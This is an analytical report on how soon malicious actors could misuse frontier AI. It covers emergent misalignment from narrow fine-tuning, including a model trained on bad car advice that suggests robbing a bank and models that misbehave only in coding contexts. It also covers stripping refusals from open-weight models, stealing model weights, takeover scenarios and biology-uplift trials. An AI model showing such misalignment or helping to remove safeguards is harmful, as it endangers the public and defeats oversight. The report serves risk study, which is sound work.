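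How often this happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting, but 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6 per cent figure is the better guide to how the model usually behaved.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found it in other fields in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the corresponding sets of correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect was about as strong in a version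 of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so an attacker would not avoid it by starting from an unrestricted model.

Wang and colleagues argue that the training brings out a character the model had already learned. They looked for patterns of internal activity that grew stronger after the training, and found one that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, and weakening it in the retrained models made them behave better, which is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the misbehaviour. They also got broad misalignment from reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for each answer instead of an example to copy. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

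Good behaviour came back just as easily in the same study, where 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. The study therefore doesn't clearly support the view that harm is the simpler goal. A model trained on a lot of text about both villains and helpful assistants seems to need little further training to imitate either. The comparison is not quite fair to either side, because OpenAI had already done the much larger job of training GPT-4o to behave well.

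Later work suggests the effect is less regular. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open-weight models, with separate runs to check for chance, and only two showed the effect consistently. Both had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after the same kind of training in all four model families it covers. The two Qwen models among them also have more than 200 billion parameters, which is consistent with a size threshold. If the threshold is real, attackers would run into the side effect more often as they get access to larger models.

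It is less clear whether learning a narrow harmful skill has to make a model misbehave more broadly. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the affected models had learned on average 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task before wider misalignment appeared, which suggests that a model can learn the skill without the broader misbehaviour. When they used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned on their main test, and did so too early to separate this clearly from learning the task. But that test includes questions about safety and harm, so it partly measured what the training had taught. Seven of the 12 models also became less truthful on unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the course of training for one narrow task and found no strong case in which a model learned the task equally well and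 stayed better behaved. They studied only one task, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

The measurements are also in dispute. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained narrowly on medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers at rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent, respectively, on questions outside their training subject. *Position* (2026) describes experiments in which harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences produced rates of 5.88 and 4.52 per cent, roughly what another group had found after training on insecure code. At least some of what these tests detect may therefore be a general disturbance from unusual training, which can occur without malicious data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a finding that the rate for the same answers shifts substantially with the choice of judge and cutoff, and describes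 the reason for the broad effect as contested.

The quick recovery may be partly an illusion. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models at first seemed to return to good behaviour after a handful of examples largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With the lengths evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

These results are mostly bad news for an attacker who wants a tool, because narrow training can give him a model that misbehaves towards everybody, including him. He also couldn't rely on a few test questions to reveal the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and well-behaved examples. They seemed fine on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers when the prompt made the setting look like programming. An attacker could find such a model obedient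 in conversation and discover the problem only during a computer break-in.

The experiments aimed to train one narrow behaviour into a model, but produced broad, intermittent malicious behaviour instead. An attacker who only wants destruction would not mind this side effect, but would gain little from it. The experiments mostly measured answers to questions, and a model that says something murderous in 6 per cent of its answers isn't pursuing murder and would be very bad at carrying out a 50-step plan. None of the studies built an optimiser with a narrow objective, and their results are some evidence that training a precise harmful goal into a model is harder than describing it.

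### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Giving a model a harmful objective matters only if the model is capable enough to pursue it. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, after testing how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. As Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, people can remove the safeguards from any model they can download. The OpenAI team therefore retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with other companies' open-weight models.

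| Tests | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | Worse on three, one point better on one | About equal or slightly better on three, clearly better on one |
| Biology, tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking contests | Worse | Not compared |
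| Simulated computer networks | Neither completed any without hints | Not compared |

The altered model refused almost nothing, and its refusals could be removed without reducing its general ability. In biology it improved substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer, but it remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity it hardly improved. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of its failures there to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, rather than to a lack of hacking knowledge.

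The model would need an estimated 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level contest problems. A well-funded attacker could perhaps afford that many attempts when privately searching published code for flaws. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders, so an attacker who needs secrecy would need a model that succeeds in fewer attempts.

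According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means that a model meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. Outsiders would find this conclusion difficult to check. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. When METR asked how OpenAI decides that a model is at the "High" level, OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal them.

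Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the special training only to their own model, so the worst case for the other open-weight models was higher than their scores suggest. This makes the release of gpt-oss look less significant, since attackers already had nearly equal alternatives, but it gives no reassurance about how much attackers could do overall. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could each add a little and together bring attackers to a dangerous level. METR adds that the study's assumed attacker leaves out some possibilities. For example, a biology start-up might retrain a model extensively for honest reasons and publish the result, which would give an attacker a better starting point than anything OpenAI tested.

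An attacker who only wanted a model to answer dangerous questions had already reached *T*(aim) but not *T*(ability). The absolute scores are out of date, and Claude Mythos Preview has since completed simulated networks much harder than any gpt-oss could manage. But the cybersecurity result probably still matters for forecasting. If specialised training adds little to a model that lacks general competence, the threat date for someone who retrains open-weight models depends mainly on when a generally competent one becomes available. He may then have little extra work to do.

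### Whether progress in alignment helps attackers

Better alignment techniques could bring both dates forward. This follows from Nielsen's argument that the danger of superintelligence comes from the power it would confer, whether people or the machine itself used it. He thinks much alignment research makes this danger worse.

One path is commercial, because alignment makes AI systems acceptable to customers, governments and the press, so companies sell more of them and invest more in building stronger ones. Nielsen's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano developed it from the mid-2010s as a way to align AI. It made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race towards superintelligence. In this way, alignment research brings *T*(ability) forward for every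 attacker, including those with no interest in controlling their systems.

The other path is that the techniques spread. Once a method exists for making a system follow its developer's wishes, militaries, intelligence agencies and criminals can use it to make systems follow theirs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the same point about constitutional AI, a method in which a language model supplies the feedback instead of people. The method's inventors acknowledged that it also makes "pernicious systems" easier to train. This path brings *T*(aim) forward, mostly for attackers who want control. It would have changed little for the attacker in the gpt-oss study, who lacked ability, but it could matter a great deal for a gang that already had a capable agent but couldn't keep it on task for a month.

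Nielsen is probably right about the direction of both effects, but he does not estimate their size in months or years. The size of the commercial effect is especially hard to judge, because companies had strong reasons to make their products follow instructions whether or not anybody called this alignment.

The usual reply is that without alignment the first builders lose control anyway. If the first superintelligent system takes power to pursue goals its developer did not intend, the catastrophe comes at about the first-existence date, before attackers can act, and delaying the threat date achieves nothing. Nielsen answers that he does not want such systems left unaligned, but that alignment is not enough, just as a swimmer needs arm strength but will not reach the Olympics by training nothing else. Unless one organisation with an aligned system comes to dominate everyone else, other groups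 will build their own systems and give them different goals.

So the two sides disagree mainly about how much alignment would achieve, and less about whether it is needed. The reply is strongest if a misaligned system would very likely seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the objection that moderate power might serve most goals as well as extreme power, and answer that extreme power does seem more useful for many goals with no limit in time or space. They also think that some research could reduce the risk of takeover without helping attackers much, such as work on goals with firm limits, or on systems that serve everyone's interests instead of only the operator's. An attacker who can retrain the system could presumably undo either, so this approach depends on keeping attackers from getting the most capable models.

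The reply is much weaker for systems short of general AI. If a developer loses control of one of those, the result may be serious, as it was for Hugging Face, but probably not a permanent takeover that would make later attackers irrelevant. Alignment still affects the threat date for these systems, because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, which delays an attacker who has only an account with an AI company. An attacker who has the model itself can remove the refusals and still have a model that follows instructions.

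## How fast a frontier ability comes within reach of weaker actors

An attacker can strip the refusals from any model he holds, so the delay comes mostly from getting a capable one. He can train one once that becomes affordable, download one that somebody has released, or steal one. Most of the research is about the cost of training, which falls quickly once a developer has shown that an ability is possible. But downloading a model will usually be faster, so the cost of training matters most for abilities that no developer is willing to release.

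### From money to ability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of who can train what. A developer spends an amount of money *i* on computation. Hardware turns the money into a number of arithmetic operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ depends on how many operations a dollar buys, and *f*ₐ on how much performance a training method gets from those operations. Performance is something developers can measure directly, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. Capabilities are what the model can do in the world, such as solving a programming problem. They may appear abruptly even while performance rises smoothly.

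Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so a given budget buys more performance each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. It leads to the access effect, which is that training a model to a fixed level of performance, such as the level a dangerous ability requires, costs less each year. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell nearly fourfold each year.

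Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to better models, because every improvement that helped the individual also helped the investor.

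If a dollar buys *g* times as much useful computation each year as it did the year before, and everybody benefits equally, an actor with 1/*r* of the leader's budget reaches each ability ln(*r*)/ln(*g*) years after the leader. This delay stays the same as long as both budgets do, so the weaker actor keeps getting better models but never catches up.

But leading developers' budgets have grown. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If costs fell tenfold a year, an actor with $1 million would wait eight months to match GPT-3 and two years to match GPT-4. Higher spending at the frontier produces new abilities sooner but lengthens the time everyone else must wait to match them.

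The leader's advantage shrinks on tasks where better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so nobody can get far ahead at that task. Some dangerous abilities may also take little computation from the start. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people develop biological weapons. The cost of computation would hardly delay anyone who wanted to train such a tool.

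Leading companies get improvements before others do because they design some of their own chips and discover many of the better algorithms, which they increasingly keep secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. Outsiders have to wait until someone leaks the methods, takes them to a new job or rediscovers them.

### How long a thousandfold fall takes

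Suppose that an ability costs $1 billion to train when a leading company first achieves it, and that an attacker has $1 million. If the cost falls *g*-fold a year, he can afford it after *t* years, where

*t* = ln(1000) / ln(*g*)

Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this kind of attacker needs a fixed ability, such as hacking a power grid, rather than whatever the best model can do that year. The attacker therefore benefits as that ability gets cheaper, even while the frontier gets more expensive.

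Published estimates of *g* differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation required for a given performance halved about every eight months, a little under a threefold reduction per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold. The highest estimates, 16-fold and about 60-fold, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's two figures result from different ways of averaging the data.

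All of these rates measure operations rather than dollars. Hardware also improves, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the growth in computation per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. The last column below combines this growth with the savings from better training.

| Yearly fall in computation | Source | Wait if costs fall at that rate | Wait if hardware also improves |
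|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 6.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.9 years | 3.4 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 3.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |

Misjudging the starting cost matters less than misjudging how fast the cost falls. If the ability initially cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, weaker actors would wait one more year with the cost falling tenfold a year, or about two more years with it falling threefold a year.

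The attacker's $1 million also pays only for the computation in one successful training run. Developers spend money on failed runs, experiments, data and engineers as well. Pilz and colleagues stress that a lot of computation doesn't guarantee a powerful model. The waits in the table are therefore probably too short for a gang working alone, whichever rate is right.

### Why the estimates disagree

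The threefold figure is the lowest partly because it covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and its data end in 2023. Since then, developers have made large gains through post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering.

For the sixfold estimate, Ho and colleagues combined the results of 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then had to separate what the models gained from more computation from what they gained from better methods, and used the equation

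*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's ability, *F* is the number of operations in its training and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they looked at families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

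The weak point in this calculation is *k*, which measures how much extra computation improves a model. Only three model families had enough data to estimate it, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The resulting estimates of improvement ranged from none to 50-fold a year. If *k* is small, extra computation accounts for little of the models' improvement, and the rest is counted as the effect of better methods.

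MIRI's post avoids this problem by drawing lines through the data. For each score level on an index of ten benchmarks, it finds the models that reached that level with the least computation to date and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The rate ranges from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of the steepness comes from the timing of model releases. Grok 3, a model from the company xAI, set the starting point at one level, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less computation, a drop too large to be explained by a week of progress in training methods.

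One critic replied that the results depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Without those two models the weighted average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic conceded the point. Other objections still stand, because newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models move some of the computation from training to running. Even so, the critic forecast that the computation needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

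The studies also differ over distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early case, a small language model called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a larger one with 3 per cent of the training computation. Ho and colleagues left out the models they knew to have learned this way, whereas MIRI's post keeps them, on the grounds that followers will use whatever models already exist. (Putting them back makes little difference to the 2025 estimate, perhaps because developers often don't disclose the practice.)

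MIRI's choice is better for estimating the threat date, since an attacker doesn't care whether his savings come from a new algorithm or from somebody else's model. Distillation also breaks the symmetry in Pilz and colleagues' model, because it helps followers but not the leader, who has no better model to copy. The delay between them can therefore shrink even if their budgets don't change. A follower who lost access to the leading models would lose that advantage.

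Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question whether everybody gets the same *g*. Earlier work estimated the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations and found that these accounted for less than tenfold. They estimate that innovations they didn't test would add less than another tenfold. They attribute most of the remaining gain to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the previous design grows with computation. They conclude that progress in algorithms has helped large developers more than small ones.

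An improvement of less than a hundredfold in 11 years is at most about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold fall takes more than 16 years. But that rate is for tiny models. At the price OpenAI reportedly paid for GPT-4, $1 million would buy around 10²³ operations. For models of that scale, Epoch AI calculates a rate of 2.23-fold a year from the same study, which shortens the wait to almost nine years. This is a long extrapolation, since the study's experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and the study doesn't measure gains from post-training or better data. It gives good reason to doubt that small developers get the full benefit of the higher rates, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much they do get.

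Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of running a model to a given benchmark score fell fivefold to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this threefold figure with the 2024 estimate for pre-training and a guess by Amodei of about fourfold a year. All three imply that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. However, they don't confirm one another, because one concerns pre-training, another concerns running costs and Amodei's is a guess.

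The ranges around the best guesses are wide. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold, and it says that correcting for differences between laboratories could make growth in one earlier estimate up to nine times slower. MIRI's overall guess is 20-fold, with a range of 2-fold to 200-fold. In the example, the attacker would wait ten years at twofold and 16 months at 200-fold. For someone who can learn from other people's models, tenfold to twentyfold seems the most reasonable assumption, which means a wait of two to three years. For someone who can't, threefold is probably closer.

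### A forecast for an AI scientist

The same arithmetic can estimate when somebody will be able to afford the computation an ability takes. In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that about 10³⁵ operations would be enough to train a language model whose scientific papers a judge couldn't tell from an expert's. Such a model could give expert advice in any science, including the biology relevant to weapons.

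The method relies on how much text the judge would have to read. If a model predicts human writing badly, the judge can recognise its text within a few sentences, but a better model's text takes longer to detect. Similarly, recognising that a coin is biased takes about a hundred times as many tosses if it lands heads 51 per cent of the time as if it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Researchers know roughly from past models how prediction errors shrink as computation grows, so they can estimate when the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains.

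The forecast assumes that the effective computation a dollar buys roughly triples each year. It also assumes that progress slows around 2040, with total gains of about 250-fold from hardware and 10,000-fold from algorithms. On this forecast, a leading laboratory could afford to train the AI scientist in the early 2030s, and the price would fall to a few million dollars by the end of that decade.

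These prices don't follow from the assumptions. Together, the two limits allow the price to fall by a factor of at most 2.5 million, so a final price of $5 million implies a starting price of at most $12.5 trillion in 2023. At that price per operation, the computation for GPT-4 would have cost a few thousand dollars, but OpenAI reportedly paid up to $100 million. If the calculation starts from GPT-4's reported cost instead, a training run ten billion times as large would still cost about $50 trillion in 2032. The early 2030s date therefore depends on computation much cheaper than what OpenAI seems to have bought.

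The requirement of 10³⁵ operations is also too high for a central estimate. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which uses the same framework, treats the result as an upper bound and shrinks it towards 10²⁵ by a factor of 5/7. If that factor applies to the exponent's distance from 25, 10³⁵ becomes about 10³², which is about 700 times less. Human scientists learn to write papers after reading a tiny fraction of the text that language models train on, which means much more efficient methods must be possible.

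The models of 2026 provide another test of the 10³⁵ figure. Training GPT-4 took a little over 10²⁵ operations, and the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, which suggests something like 10²⁷ operations for a leading model in early 2026. That is a hundred million times less than 10³⁵. Even if better methods had made each operation twenty times more effective every year since 2023, the effective total would still be more than ten thousand times too small. Yet Claude Mythos Preview could already complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, and OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company.

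None of this shows that a 2026 model could write a paper that would fool an expert judge, so the estimate could still be right about that. But that is the wrong standard for dating the threat, because an attacker needs only the abilities that he and his associates lack. At least in hacking, those abilities have arrived with far less computation than it would take to imitate an expert in everything. They will also cost less at first, so weaker actors will get them sooner.

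### How far open-weight models trail

Measured delays for attackers who download a model are much shorter than the waits in the table. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by about four months. In July 2026 AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Estimates from two years earlier ranged from a few months to a year, though they used different measures. If AISI's range held for Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would appear between August and November 2026.

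A thousandfold fall in training cost takes years, but open-weight models catch up in months because their developers don't wait for costs to fall nearly that far. At tenfold a year, the cost of training falls only about 2.2-fold in four months. Companies that follow this closely must have budgets not far below the leaders', or must save a great deal through distillation. They then release their models for free, so an attacker who downloads one benefits from a large company's spending.

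He still has to run it. The largest open-weight models need more memory than a home computer has, so he would have to rent or buy a server, or wait for a smaller model. Toner says that a high-end gaming chip can often do a task only a couple of years after it required a world-class computing cluster. She doesn't cite a measurement, and the figure will vary with the task.

MIRI's post compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out about seven and a half months after the first, took roughly a tenth of the training computation and scored higher. The older model has 72 billion parameters and the newer one 30 billion. With a common form of compression that stores each parameter in four bits, they take 36 and 15 gigabytes, so the newer one fits on a high-end gaming card and the older one generally doesn't. The comparison shows that once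 an ability exists in a mid-sized model, it can reach home computers in less than a year. It doesn't measure the lag behind the frontier, because neither model was the best in the world when it came out.

### What the lags leave out

Models with equal benchmark scores can cost different amounts to run. Alibaba's smaller model was more expensive to use than the larger one, because it cost about as much per token (a word or part of a word) and wrote many more tokens in each answer. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern at the frontier, where the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose between threefold and 18-fold a year even though the price of any fixed score fell. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

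How much this matters depends on the attack. MIRI's post cites a study in which a successful software exploit cost about $24, which almost any criminal could pay. An operation like the one against Hugging Face, with more than a thousand agents working for days, would cost far more, and an attacker who can download the model may be unable to afford to run that many copies. Falling prices will help, though unevenly. The price of reaching the highest band of scores on a test of graduate-level science fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

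Benchmarks can also miss small differences in reliability that compound over a long plan. An ordinary test would hardly separate a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right from one that gets 98 per cent, but over 50 independent steps the first would succeed 61 per cent of the time and the second 36 per cent. Developers also sometimes train models for the tests, and a distilled model may imitate its teacher best on the kinds of question that its developer checks. The true lag is therefore probably longer than the benchmark lag for long attacks. Small differences in reliability matter less when an attack is short and easily repeated.

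The lag also depends on developers continuing to release open-weight models, which they could stop doing. If every company with a nearly leading open-weight model stopped releasing new ones, the best free model would stop improving and the gap would grow by a month every month. But the cost of training would keep falling. If it fell tenfold a year, the attacker with $1 million would wait about three years for the billion-dollar ability instead of four months. Somebody with $50 million who believed in open software could train and release an equivalent after about 16 months, and the attacker would then have it too. A halt to releases would therefore allow more time for restrictions and defences, but how much depends on the least cautious developer who can afford the training run.

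### Stealing the model

Training a model is expensive, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing, so an actor who can steal one doesn't have to wait for training costs to fall. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. How soon they could steal a model depends on the developer's security, about which outsiders know little.

The developer can't lock away the file containing the model's weights, because researchers need it for their work and the company's servers have to load it in usable form to answer customers. A thief could break in through a software supplier, trick an employee into giving up a password, or bribe someone. Intelligence services have the money and skill to try all of these, and their own governments protect them from arrest. A state that can't train a leading model may therefore be able to steal one within months,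 or even before its developer announces it.

Once a copy of a model leaks, the developer cannot get it back. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted it on the message board 4chan. Similarly, in 2017 a group published hacking tools it had taken from the US National Security Agency, and within months other attackers used one of them to cause more than $10 billion of damage. A state that steals a model for its own use would probably keep it secret, so the theft would bring forward only that state's threat date. Criminals would be more likely to sell copies, and a buyer might publish the model.

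Falling training costs also make theft more likely, because more companies will have a model worth stealing. Suppose that each company has a 5 per cent chance of losing its model in a given year, and that thefts are independent. With ten such companies, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 40 per cent. The newcomers may also have worse security than the first company to train such a model. If training costs fall tenfold a year, a start-up with $100 million could train the billion-dollar model one year after the leader did. That is two years before the attacker with $1 million could train it himself, and he might find the start-up much easier to steal from than the leader.

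## What malicious actors can do with AI now, and how many would try

Someone who downloads or steals a capable model still has to supply the rest of the attack, including the equipment and time. A model that is dangerous in the hands of someone with a laboratory and a year to spare can therefore be nearly useless to someone with only a laptop and a weekend.

### Two attackers with the same model

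Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes before testing how much a model would help them. He divides each attribute into four or five levels and fills in two invented profiles: a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, and a gang of five that wants money.

| Attribute | What it covers | Researcher | Gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill in running and altering AI models | Can run his own copy of a model | Can build software and automated workflows around a model |
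| Domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field, without AI | Some specific expertise | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organisation | Number of people and how they divide the work | Alone | Five people with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure | Equipment and access the attacker already has | A shared university laboratory | Commercial attack tools and rented servers |
| Money | What the attacker could still buy | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
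| Time | How long the attacker will keep at it, including preparation | One to six months | One day to one week |

Suppose both download the same model, which answers technical questions well and writes working attack code but loses track of any project that lasts more than a few days. The gang has already reached its threat date, because the model supplies the knowledge of the target that the gang lacks, and the job is short enough for the model to keep track of. The researcher has not reached his, because he already knows the biology. Zhang suggests that he would gain more from help with planning and logistics, which this model can't sustain for months. If a later version could keep track of long projects, his threat date might arrive even if it knew no more biology.

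A developer who tested the model only on biology questions would miss that change. Zhang recommends giving trained biologists long planning tasks to test for the researcher, and measuring how much the model speeds up research on a target over several sessions to test for the gang. He also warns that two companies can seem to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers.

An inconsistency in Zhang's example shows how much a single level can matter. Zhang puts the researcher at the level of someone who can run his own copy of a model, but describes him as having little experience beyond consumer chat services. If the description is right, the researcher has to get past an AI company's refusals and monitoring, whereas at the level Zhang assigns, he can download a model from which somebody else has removed the refusals.

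### Biology

The most alarming claims about biology concern people with no training. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in a policy dialogue, Chan writes that AI tools can help unsophisticated groups develop biological or chemical weapons "at an expert level", but he cites no experiment.

The best experiment so far only weakly supports that claim. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. All participants took a four-hour course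 in using language models, then received safety training and a list of objectives, but nobody taught them any technique or told them which supplies to use.

The tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the virus to be made was harmless. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

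With so few successes, that comparison is a poor measure of the size of any effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

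Other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group.

Where the novices got stuck matters for forecasting. Biologists often say that laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which a chat model can't easily teach. More than half the people without AI managed cell culture, far more than Hong and colleagues expected, though it had seemed a good example of work that needs such skill. DNA assembly was much harder, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents for it. Those are errors of information, and newer or more specialised models may well make fewer of them. Tacit skill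 still mattered somewhat, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But if wrong information was much of what held the novices back, the result could go out of date quickly.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing, and they did the tasks separately instead of making one product from start to finish. But they had only 39 four-hour sessions, about four weeks of full-time work, and could not study at home. A determined attacker could spend much longer and would have a better model, because those in the trial are now more than a year old.

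Anthropic has reached more worrying conclusions about its newer models. In 2026 it judged that its models had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for help with novel ones. It wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These findings do not contradict the trial, because they concern later models, and the quoted remark is about attackers much better equipped than an undergraduate working alone.

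Such findings also depend on how a company handles doubt. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that ruling out its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". A cautious company that cannot rule out a threshold will treat it as reached before anyone has demonstrated the harm. That is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but it means the date of the finding is a poor estimate of when the threat begins.

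### Forecasts of an epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, tried to connect test results like these to the chance of a disaster. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's estimate was 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments.

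Most participants expected AI not to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, before the study came out. The institute thinks AI had probably also met another of the study's conditions, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

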